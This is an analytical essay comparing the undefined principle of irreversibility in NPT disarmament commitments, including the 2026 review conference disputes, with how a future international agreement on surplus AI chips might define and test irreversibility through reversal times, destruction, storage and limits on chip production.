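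The Non-Aligned Movement can point out that the reserve was meant as insurance for an uncertain period after the Cold War, yet the United States still has it more than thirty years later. An American official cited it when New START expired. Ford would answer that the reserve was kept for such situations. His argument explains why a government might begin to disarm, while the Movement is asking when other states should count the result as disarmament. A treaty could satisfy both by allowing a reserve that shrinks on a fixed schedule, but the government would then have to give up its insurance even if the world had not become safer.

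Ford also doubts that irreversibility is always good, even where a state could achieve it. He cites the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 left open whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival were at stake. He argues that a state that could face such a threat would be mad to give up the option of rearming. In his view, lasting disarmament has depended much more on politics than on treaty clauses. Argentina and Brazil ended their early weapons programmes and set up a joint inspection agency after both replaced military governments with democracies. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for security assurances. Ford thinks it might understandably have mixed feelings about that decision now, but he adds that it could not have maintained or effectively used the weapons.

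Ford was speaking only for himself, at a workshop in 2024. His speech strongly suggests that an experienced American official can regard a strict definition as harmful, but it is weak evidence of why five governments accepted an undefined term in 2000 and again in 2010.

### Secrecy

Governments might avoid defining irreversibility because a definition would lead to inspections, and inspectors might learn too much about secret warhead designs. Even a reversal time could be sensitive, because a state that declared it would need three years to restore a hundred warheads would tell its rivals how long they had to act in a crisis. These reasons are inferred from what officials might fear, and none of the five states gave them in its report.

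The five nuclear-weapon states could have defined "irreversible" for things that reveal no weapon designs, such as diluted uranium, demolished plants and closed test sites, but they did not. France called the dismantling of its plants irreversible but did not offer a general test that another country could apply. The United States and Russia published details of their uranium programme without using the word. Secrecy may well explain why the 2010 actions do not mention warheads, but there must be another reason the parties left the word undefined for everything else.

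### Consensus and plain difficulty

There is little sign that any of the five nuclear-weapon states had to block a definition, though each could have done so by withholding consensus. The New Agenda Coalition's draft of 2000 did not define irreversibility, so the negotiators who weakened that draft had no definition to remove.

Consensus probably mattered in a less direct way, because delegations find it easier to repeat old wording than to agree on new wording, even when the old wording no longer makes sense. Ford notes that in 2010 the parties reaffirmed the Thirteen Steps of 2000, including those on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, START III and the Trilateral Initiative, all of which had collapsed by then. The parties did not update steps that had become impossible, so it is not surprising that they also left the vague step on irreversibility as it was.

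The argument that the term was left undefined because it is hard to define rests on the behavior of non-nuclear-weapon states. They have no warheads or weapon designs to protect, and many want the principle of irreversibility to be as strict as possible. Yet Norway and the United Kingdom found that these states also mostly reaffirmed the principle without explaining how they applied it. Canada listed UN resolutions it had co-sponsored. Australia listed its support for the treaty banning nuclear tests, talks on a ban on producing weapons material, safeguards and nuclear-weapon-free zones. These are sensible policies, but it is not obvious which of them would be hard to reverse.

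The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states, drafted a reporting template. Under action 2, the group suggested that governments describe their "national policy on irreversibility, verifiability and transparency" and their support for relevant UN resolutions. It suggested that the five nuclear-weapon states also report on progress towards binding verification of surplus material. As Norway and the United Kingdom describe it, the template has no questions about how long a reversal would take or what would have to be rebuilt. Answering those questions would force a government to say what it means by "irreversible".

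This comparison is limited because a state without weapons also has less to report. But other attempts to set a standard had similar difficulty. The IAEA, which had technical experts and no arsenal to defend, has never put a number on its test of "practically irrecoverable" material. The 39 states that offered a definition of irreversibility in 2026, 38 of them without nuclear weapons, set no threshold either.

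The most likely explanation is that the term was hard to define and nobody with influence had much reason to try. The five nuclear-weapon states could accept a vague principle, and the states that wanted more spent their effort on getting it accepted and on whom it should bind. This is an inference from a patchy record, and a single set of negotiating instructions could overturn it. It also does not clear the five of responsibility, since a government can benefit from a vague term and later defend it without having planned the vagueness.

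### The 2026 dispute over whom the principle binds

The 2026 review conference gives the clearest public view of such a defence. Its president, Do Hung Viet, issued a second revision of his draft final document (Rev.2) on 17 May, and delegations discussed it the next day in a meeting that observers could attend. NPT News in Review's *The Arts of Transparency and Compromise* (2026) describes this as unusual, because delegations typically settle the text in private in the last week.

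Paragraph 12 of the preamble reaffirmed the parties' commitment to irreversibility, verifiability and transparency, and linked them to obligations under Article VI and to "nuclear disarmament-related commitments". Article VI binds every party, but in practice this wording would have put most of the pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states.

Russia proposed deleting the link between the three principles and Article VI. Its delegate said that all parties must apply the principles to every provision of the treaty, and that singling out Article VI was unacceptable. Under Russia's version, parties would apply them "in relation to the implementation of their obligations under the Treaty". The only public record of the exchange is an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), so individual words may be wrong, but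 Russia's argument is clear.

Russia had a good textual argument, because Action 2, which every party accepted in 2010, covers "the implementation of their treaty obligations" and does not single out Article VI. A paper from the 2024 preparatory session, published by the United Nations, uses almost the same words. Even the 39 states led by Norway and Britain asked the 2026 conference to reaffirm that all states should apply the principles to their "disarmament and non-proliferation treaty obligations". Other states emphasized disarmament. In March 2026, twelve non-nuclear-weapon states submitted a paper, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that describes the three principles as "indispensable for nuclear disarmament".

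Russia also wanted to delete "nuclear disarmament-related commitments", which could have mattered more. The parties have made most of their specific disarmament promises at review conferences, not in the treaty. If the principles applied only to "obligations under the Treaty", a government could argue that they did not cover the Thirteen Steps or the 2010 action plan. Russia's wording would have applied irreversibility to more parts of the treaty while possibly excluding the most specific disarmament promises.

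Russia's record suggests that respect for agreed wording was not its only motive. In its 2015 report, Russia had itself linked "verified and irreversible reduction" to its obligations under Article VI. Rauf (2026) reports in *The Bomb Wins Again* that at the 2026 conference Russia objected to the phrase "total elimination" of nuclear arsenals, which is the wording of the undertaking the five gave in 2000, and preferred "ultimate and complete elimination". Rauf, a former IAEA official, is scathing about all five governments, but if his account is right, Russia opposed agreed language that committed it, even though it defended agreed language that spread the duty to others.

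Iran answered that all parties should apply the principles, "particularly the nuclear-weapon States". Mexico later said it agreed with "the additions" to the paragraph, but did not make clear whose additions it meant. None of the other four nuclear-weapon states asked to speak when Viet took up the paragraph, so it is unclear whether they agreed with Russia, preferred the draft or were content to let Russia make the argument.

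The next paragraph, on compliance with non-proliferation obligations, produced the opposite dispute. Those obligations fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. Iran wanted the paragraph to cover disarmament as well, while the United States wanted to keep the emphasis on non-proliferation because several earlier paragraphs already dealt with Article VI. In the same afternoon, Russia objected to a paragraph that singled out disarmament and the United States defended one that singled out non-proliferation. This fits the explanation that each state wants the strict wording to apply to others, and fits it better than anything in the national reports except the demands on North Korea. But the explanation concerns a dispute over who must act, and nobody in the exchange on paragraph 12 proposed to define irreversibility.

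The talks then moved behind closed doors, and the next draft, Rev.3, appeared on 21 May. Viet had cut the preamble from 19 clauses to 7 and the main text from 93 paragraphs to 45 (Elbahtimy 2026, *One Day To Go*). Neither Elbahtimy, who co-wrote the VERTIC study on irreversibility, nor Rauf, who compared the last two drafts, mentions what became of paragraph 12. It seems quite likely that Viet deleted it, since most of the preamble was gone, but he also merged several themes into other paragraphs, so some version of it may have survived. Also on 21 May, according to UNODA, a group of states submitted a working paper on the principle of irreversibility, which suggests that its supporters were still pressing for it.

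Other changes in Rev.3 would have affected irreversibility without using the word. The draft no longer called on the United States and Russia to keep to the limits of New START. But it would have given each of the five a session at future review conferences where other states could question its national report, with UNODA collecting questions in advance. A delegation could have asked, for example, why the United States had never described its uranium purchase as irreversible, or how quickly Russia could redeploy its stored warheads. Elbahtimy calls these sessions the most concrete element of the draft and notes that the five had been reluctant to accept such a mechanism.

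Viet circulated the final draft, CRP.4, at midnight as the last day began. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), the draft limited the reports to the next review cycle, dropped the requirement for "interactive discussion" and moved the sessions to a "private plenary", which probably excluded outside organisations. It also dropped the paragraph on ridding the Korean Peninsula of nuclear weapons, a week after 86 parties had endorsed a joint statement on North Korea. Rauf adds that in the last drafts the parties "recalled" the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 but no longer "reaffirmed" them.

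Elbahtimy reports that these deletions looked to many non-nuclear-weapon states like the result of heavy lobbying by the nuclear-armed states. The need for consensus clearly shaped the text, since Viet removed whatever he thought delegations could not agree on. He never put the draft to the conference, so the parties adopted neither Russia's wording nor the wording Russia opposed, and action 2 still stands as they wrote it in 2010.

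### Britain's work on a definition

Britain has tried to make the term more specific, which does not fit the theory that all five governments are working together to keep it vague. In the 2021 survey they wrote together, Britain and Norway recommended that future conferences "add more specific substance" to the principle and that every party report on how it applies the principle. Britain also helped organise the Wilton Park dialogues and supported the 2023, 2025 and 2026 joint statements on irreversibility.

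The 2026 statement, which Norway delivered, contains two points that a nuclear-weapon state might have been expected to resist. The 39 states want discussion of irreversibility to focus mainly on what the nuclear-weapon states do. They also acknowledge that disarmament becomes "significantly more irreversible" when a legally binding obligation to eliminate all nuclear weapons underpins it. By endorsing the statement, Britain accepted the emphasis that Russia tried to remove from paragraph 12. Britain did not defend that emphasis when Russia spoke on 18 May, although it spoke soon afterwards on peaceful uses and inspections. It may have seen no need, since the draft already contained what it wanted.

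Britain's support is good evidence that the nuclear-weapon states have no joint policy of avoiding the subject, but it has required little of Britain so far, since the definition does not oblige it to destroy anything. A government can sincerely want to understand irreversibility better without wanting to apply it to its own arsenal. Meanwhile, Britain has raised the ceiling on its warhead stockpile and kept its right to withdraw material from IAEA safeguards.

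Britain could settle the doubt by following its own recommendation and listing its past reductions in its next national report. It could identify which ones it considers irreversible and estimate how long each would take to undo. The air force's nuclear role would be an awkward entry, because Britain gave it up in 1998 and now plans to restore it, so to be honest it would have to describe that step as reversible. The other four nuclear-weapon states would then have to decide whether to publish similar lists, and any reasons they gave for refusing would be better evidence of their motives than anything in their reports so far.

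## Which kinds of irreversibility an agreement on surplus AI chips would need

Governments negotiating limits on AI chips could define "irreversible" before anyone had to comply, which the NPT's parties did not do. No agreement limiting AI chips exists, but researchers have published draft terms that cover surplus chips. These are the advanced AI processors a state holds beyond what an agreement would let it operate.

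A surplus could arise in several ways. An agreement might ban large training runs (the computations that create new AI models), leaving developers with no use for some of the chips they had bought for that purpose. It might cap the number of chips a state may operate, which would make any chips above the cap surplus. Or an owner might have to switch off a data centre because inspectors couldn't tell what it was doing.

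Companies would still want most of the surplus chips. The Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, an older chip, costs more to rent than it did several years ago because demand has outrun supply. If the agreement allowed it, companies would gladly use chips from banned training runs to run existing models. A government would therefore have more reason to take back surplus chips than obsolete warheads.

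### What the draft agreements require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects AI far more capable than humans to be extremely dangerous. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that.

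Under Article V, each state has 120 days to bring every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities it has declared to the coalition's technical body. Broken, surplus and retired chips count as working chips until that body certifies their destruction. Nobody may destroy chips without supervision, or salvage and resell their parts without permission. New START's counting rule was more lenient, since a warhead left the total once a crew took it off its missile.

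Article V does not require owners to destroy surplus chips. A chip could stay in a declared facility, switched off, for as long as the agreement lasted. Under Article VII, if monitoring cannot show that chips are not doing banned work, the owner must power them off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off.

Under Article VI, monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared facility, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could also cap annual output to prevent stockpiling that would shorten "the time required for a Party to develop ASI after withdrawal", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. This concept is very close to a reversal time, though the draft sets no minimum for it.

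Scher and colleagues would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, because a state could otherwise join the agreement, build up its chip factories and then leave. Those factories would keep producing long after any one chip had worn out. If monitoring production proved impossible, they would ban new AI chips altogether.

Scher and colleagues also discuss the main objection to their plan, that a state could break out quickly because the chips still exist. They think rebuilding might take a decade or more if the coalition scrapped both the chips and the industry that makes them. They chose the more permissive version to keep the benefits of existing AI and make the plan easier to accept, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries a similar draft. Its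 notes describe gathering chips into declared facilities as the only feasible option "short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles", and add that it would make a persistent violator's chips easier to destroy later. Scher and colleagues have the same sentence, but with "disable" in place of "destroy".

Other researchers have concentrated on chips in use. Scher and colleagues draw on 2025 papers by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues for methods of checking what chips are doing. They draw on *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) by Aarne, Fist and Withers for controls built into the chips. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that good versions of these controls would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Such controls might let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely.

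Built-in controls would be less useful for making a reduction irreversible. The estimate of two to five years assumes a government that tampers in secret and fears being caught. A government that has openly left the agreement no longer fears that, and it has the chips and as much time as it needs to try to disable the controls.

The draft's articles on chips therefore leave the central questions open: when an owner must destroy surplus chips instead of storing them, how long storage may last, and how much warning a production cap should preserve. They leave the method of destruction to an annex.

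### How chips differ from plutonium

Destroying a chip is much simpler than disposing of plutonium. The United States and Russia argued for years over whether diluted plutonium was still recoverable, but nobody can turn shredded silicon back into a processor. Inspectors can also look at a chip and record its serial number, which they could not do with a plutonium pit. They would still need to test a sample of the chips before they are destroyed, because a government could hand over broken chips and keep the working ones.

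A destroyed chip is easy to replace, though. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Because chips differ in performance, Epoch AI also counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic. By that measure, companies had bought 20.2 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which implies sales of roughly 14 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or 1.2 million a month.

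Output has grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, monthly sales reached about 3 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, and the total sold by December was probably near 50 million. Both figures are extrapolations, but they fit Epoch AI's report that shipments of Google's own chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. All these numbers are rough, since most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a range whose top is about twice its bottom.

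Chips also age far faster than plutonium pits. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years. Developers often stop using a leading chip for their largest models before then, at a median of 3.9 years after its release, because each new generation does more work for the same money and electricity. The estimates of working life are for chips in service, however, and a chip stored switched off in a dry room probably lasts longer, so waiting might not eliminate a surplus.

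Better algorithms make old chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite research that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a million stored chips could do what 27 million can do today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. The draft would therefore ban much AI research as well as large training runs. Plutonium has no close equivalent, since a new warhead design might need somewhat less of it, but the amount needed would not fall by two-thirds every year.

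The nuclear-weapon states mostly built their own weapons plants, whereas states that want AI chips depend on a few foreign companies. CNAS reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and that three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. China is building its own supply chain, and Huawei accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025. A state that wanted to replace destroyed chips would usually need another country's cooperation, while Russia could make new plutonium without it.

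This concentration would help inspectors follow new chips, but many existing chips are hard to find. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its survey of large data centres covers only about 26% of the world's AI computing power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, but are much less sure that agencies could find smaller ones.

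### An illustration: one million surplus chips

Suppose an agreement leaves a state with a surplus of one million H100-equivalents. That is about 2% of the likely world total, and close to the 1.1 million that Epoch AI projected for the largest data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, in mid-2026. If the state gave up these chips, how long would it need to regain the computing power?

If the chips are switched off and sealed in their racks, the state would need only days to break the seals and turn on the power. If they are in a warehouse, it must also install them. Epoch AI assumes about three months between a chip's sale and its first use, which is a reasonable guide to how long this would take.

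If the state has destroyed the chips but factories run freely, the time to replace them is the stock divided by monthly output:

1,000,000 ÷ 3,000,000 = one third of a month, or about 10 days

At the average output of 2025, the world would have taken about 26 days to make a million chips. No state could buy all of that output, because other customers have already booked much of it. Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. With those shares of current output, the United States could replace a million chips in two weeks and China in a little over three months. Both would then need time to install them.

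For the last case, suppose the agreement also removes factory capacity, so that the state's suppliers can make no more than 50,000 chips a month (an invented number). Replacing a million chips would then take 20 months even if the state took every chip they made.

| What happens to the chips | Time to obtain a million | Time to install | Reversal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed in their racks | None | Days | Days |
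| Sealed in a warehouse | None | 3 months | 3 months |
| Destroyed, factories unrestricted, American share of output | 2 weeks | 3 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Destroyed, factories unrestricted, Chinese share of output | Just over 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Destroyed, factories cut to 50,000 a month | 20 months | 3 months | Nearly 2 years |

For the United States, destroying the chips would therefore add only about two weeks to the reversal time of storing them in a warehouse. This strongly supports the view that destruction buys little unless the agreement also constrains production. The reverse is true as well. If factories could make only 50,000 chips a month but the million old ones were still in their racks, the state would have them running within days. A government that wants its computing power back will use the fastest source it has:

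reversal time = the shortest of (time to reopen stored chips, time to replace destroyed ones, time to bring out hidden ones)

An agreement has to slow all of these, because slowing only one leaves the others as they were.

Monitoring the factories without cutting their capacity would give other states warning but would not slow replacement much. A state bound by an output cap could leave the agreement and ask its suppliers to restart their idle machines. A working factory can bring idle capacity back within months. CNAS reports that TSMC was using about 70% of its capacity for one advanced type of chip in early 2025 and nearly all of it by the end of the year. Building a new factory takes two to four years, sometimes longer, so a cap that left the machines in place would be much easier to reverse than one that removed them.

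The case against destruction alone has two weak points. First, it assumes the state can buy new chips. A country that other suppliers refused to serve might wait years for replacements, so destruction would constrain it much more. Second, the effect is unequal even between the two leading powers. China would need about twice as long as the United States to recover from the same cut, so Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for limits on the factories that supply American companies.

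The difference between days and three months could also matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed, would need two years to reach the banned amount of training. By the same arithmetic, a million could reach it in about 17 minutes. A real training run would not divide the work so neatly, but a state that reopened a sealed data centre might finish even a run hundreds of times larger before other governments had agreed on a response. Three months would at least give them time to act.

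Irreversible cuts to surplus chips could not prevent a first violation. About 400 H100s could reach the banned amount in a month, so a state that still had millions of chips running permitted services could use some of them to train a banned model as soon as it expelled the inspectors, without needing its surplus. The cuts would still limit how large a programme the state could run after leaving.

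### The four meanings applied to chips

An agreement would need a binding rule against replacing the destroyed chips, because companies routinely scrap old processors and buy better ones. Without such a rule, a government could shred a million old chips in front of inspectors, announce an irreversible reduction, and order a million new ones several times as powerful, all without violating the agreement. The INF Treaty had such a rule for missiles, and once the rule lapsed, the destruction of the old missiles no longer mattered much.

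Legal irreversibility is not sufficient because, as in nuclear agreements, states insist on being able to leave. Scher and colleagues plan for this by asking what a state could do after withdrawal. A permanent rule would also conflict with their purpose, because they want the halt to end once researchers can show that more capable AI is safe, which could take decades. States that gave up chips might later have good reason to want more, whereas states that eliminated their nuclear weapons would ideally never want them back. An agreement on chips therefore needs a long reversal time more than permanence.

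Physical irreversibility is necessary only in some circumstances. If other governments need a year to respond to a violation, a million working chips cannot stay in the warehouses of the state that owns them, even under seal. If governments could respond within weeks, for example by cutting off supplies or disabling a data centre, storage in a warehouse might be enough. An agreement could also put the chips in a country that would refuse to return them early. The chips would then not need to be destroyed, but the agreement would rely on the host country's promise, which is easier to reverse than destruction.

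Institutional irreversibility, which here means limits on the factories, suppliers and engineers that could replace the chips, accounts for 20 of the 23 months in the last row of the table. It also comes closest to being enough on its own, because chips in use wear out in three to six years, and a state that cannot replace them eventually loses them. A nuclear-weapon state that stopped making plutonium would still have its old plutonium for generations. But limits on replacing chips work too slowly to deal with a surplus in its first years, and stored chips may not wear out at the same rate.

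Full institutional irreversibility would be far too costly, because the same companies make processors and memory for phones, cars and computers. Drafters would have to identify the parts of the industry that mainly serve AI. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, but a far smaller share of advanced processor manufacturing. Limiting this memory and packaging would therefore hurt phone makers less than limiting processor manufacturing.

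It would also be easier to undo than a limit on the processor factories. CNAS notes that packaging was the main bottleneck in 2023 and that capacity has expanded considerably since. Memory makers can also switch production from ordinary memory to the type that AI chips use, though they then make less of the ordinary kind. A country that wanted AI chips again could use the large industry that remained, much as a French government that wanted more weapons material could use France's civilian nuclear plants.

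The limits would have to cover companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands as well as in the two leading powers. Taiwan is the hardest case, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and China claims it. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States, even though it is not a party to the NPT, and that it could join a chip agreement in a similar way.

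An agreement does not need to be politically irreversible, and it would be unwise to count on that. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet want such an agreement. The commercial interests against it are also very large. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, more than twice the figure a year before. South Africa could rely on a new government that had always opposed the bomb, but no major power has a comparable movement against computing. A government that signed because it feared superintelligence might change its mind if the fear faded or a rival seemed to be cheating. The agreement should be designed to hold for a while after a government changes its mind.

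An agreement would need more than one kind of irreversibility. To make reversal take a year or more, it would need a binding rule against replacing the chips, fewer factories able to supply new ones, and a requirement to put the old chips out of the state's reach by destroying them or sending them abroad.

### Whether to store or destroy the surplus

The most obvious reason to store chips instead of destroying them is that they are worth a lot of money. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a million H100s would be worth roughly $31 billion. Private companies own most AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the American government took chips to destroy them, the Constitution would probably require it to compensate the owners. If the chips were stored,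 owners would keep their property and have less to object to, and legislators would have less spending to approve.

Storing the chips also allows the parties to use them again. If researchers found a reliable way to make advanced AI safe, the parties could return the chips to use in medicine or science instead of building new ones. If one party cheated, the others could restore their own computing power so that the cheater could not dominate them. Governments might accept much deeper cuts if they could reverse them, as Ford argues the United States did when it kept a reserve of warheads.

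Those who favour destruction can answer that a government that seizes a store of chips gets all of them at once. Even if the officials who sealed the store are sincere, it will pass to successors who may not be. Storage also needs guarding for as long as the agreement lasts, whereas inspectors need to watch a chip being shredded only once. If each side has a large store, each has a reason to reopen its own first in a crisis, in case the other is about to do so. The US National Academy of Sciences saw the same danger in plans to let disarmed states keep the means to rebuild nuclear weapons.

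Continued chip production weakens the financial argument for storing old chips instead of destroying them. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years, so in five years the owner could buy the same capacity for roughly a quarter of the price. Destroying old chips would then cost little more than letting them go out of date. If the agreement cuts production by limiting chip factories, old chips hold their value much better because nobody can buy newer ones in quantity. That gives owners more reason to store them, but it also makes storage more dangerous for everyone else, because the stored chips are then the fastest way to rebuild a large AI programme.

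The choice between storing and destroying surplus chips depends mainly on how quickly other states could respond to a reopened store and on whether algorithms keep improving. If governments are confident they could respond within a month, and the ban on research works, storage is better because it costs less and is easier to agree on. Installing a million stored chips would take three months, which leaves enough time to respond, and the chips would not become more dangerous in storage. If the response would take six months, storage on the state's own territory fails. If research continues in secret and the computation needed to reach a given capability still falls threefold a year, the store becomes more dangerous every year, and destroying it early is much safer.

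The second set of assumptions seems more realistic. Governments took years to respond to the Russian missile that, according to the United States, broke the INF Treaty's range limit, and research is harder to monitor than hardware because it needs little equipment. Destruction is therefore the better choice in the long run, provided that the agreement also limits factories. In the first year or two, before the parties know whether the agreement will hold, storage in a third country may be the most they would accept. The agreement could set a date after which the host would destroy a fixed share of the chips each year unless all the parties agreed to stop. If the parties did nothing, the chips would then be destroyed, whereas under the draft by Scher and colleagues they would stay in storage indefinitely.

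### A clause with a threshold and a test

Step 5, in which the NPT's parties agreed to apply the principle of irreversibility, does not identify who must act, how hard reversal must be or who decides. A clause on surplus chips could cover all of this in one paragraph:

> Each Party shall make reductions in its surplus AI chips irreversible. A reduction is irreversible if the Party would need at least twelve months, from the decision to reverse it, to bring back into operation half of the computing power it gave up. The Technical Body shall estimate this time for each Party every six months. It shall assume that the Party has left the Agreement and is using every stored chip, factory and supplier within its reach, and shall adopt the shortest time that the evidence reasonably supports. The estimate stands unless every member of the Executive Council rejects it. If the estimate is shorter than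 twelve months, the Party and the Parties that supply it shall bring it to at least twelve months within 90 days by destroying chips, placing them beyond the Party's control or removing production capacity.

The clause measures irreversibility by how long reversal would take and does not prescribe a method. In the example of a million chips, sealed racks and warehouses would fail the test. Destroying the chips would also fail, for both China and the United States, if factories could produce without limits. If factories were limited to 50,000 chips a month, the state would need ten months to obtain half a million chips and three more to install the last of them, so destruction would narrowly pass. Under step 5, a government could present any of these measures as applying the principle of irreversibility.

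Twelve months is only an example. Negotiators might settle on six months or three years, depending on how long they need to detect a reversal, agree on a response and carry it out. The threshold is half the computing power because a state that has recovered that much is already a serious concern, and measuring the time to recover every chip would overstate how long the state needs to get there. As algorithms improve, half may become too high a threshold. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change some limits immediately in an emergency, for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve the change. The drafters could allow this fraction to be changed in the same way.

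The rule on rejecting estimates departs from the draft by Scher and colleagues, which lets either the United States or China veto the technical body's decisions. A government could therefore block a finding against itself. The joint commission for the American–Russian plutonium agreement had a similar weakness, since it could decide only by consensus. Washington and Beijing might refuse to give up the veto, in which case each could prevent the test from being applied to its own chips, even if the clause had a clear meaning and threshold.

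The estimate would also be uncertain, mostly because of hidden chips. If the technical body believed that a state might have half a million of them, it would have to put the reversal time at three months or less, even if the state had destroyed everything it declared. An honest government could therefore get a failing result that destroying more chips would not fix. It could improve the result only by letting inspectors look in more places, so the clause would reward openness. Governments with secret military data centres would find those wider inspections hard to accept.
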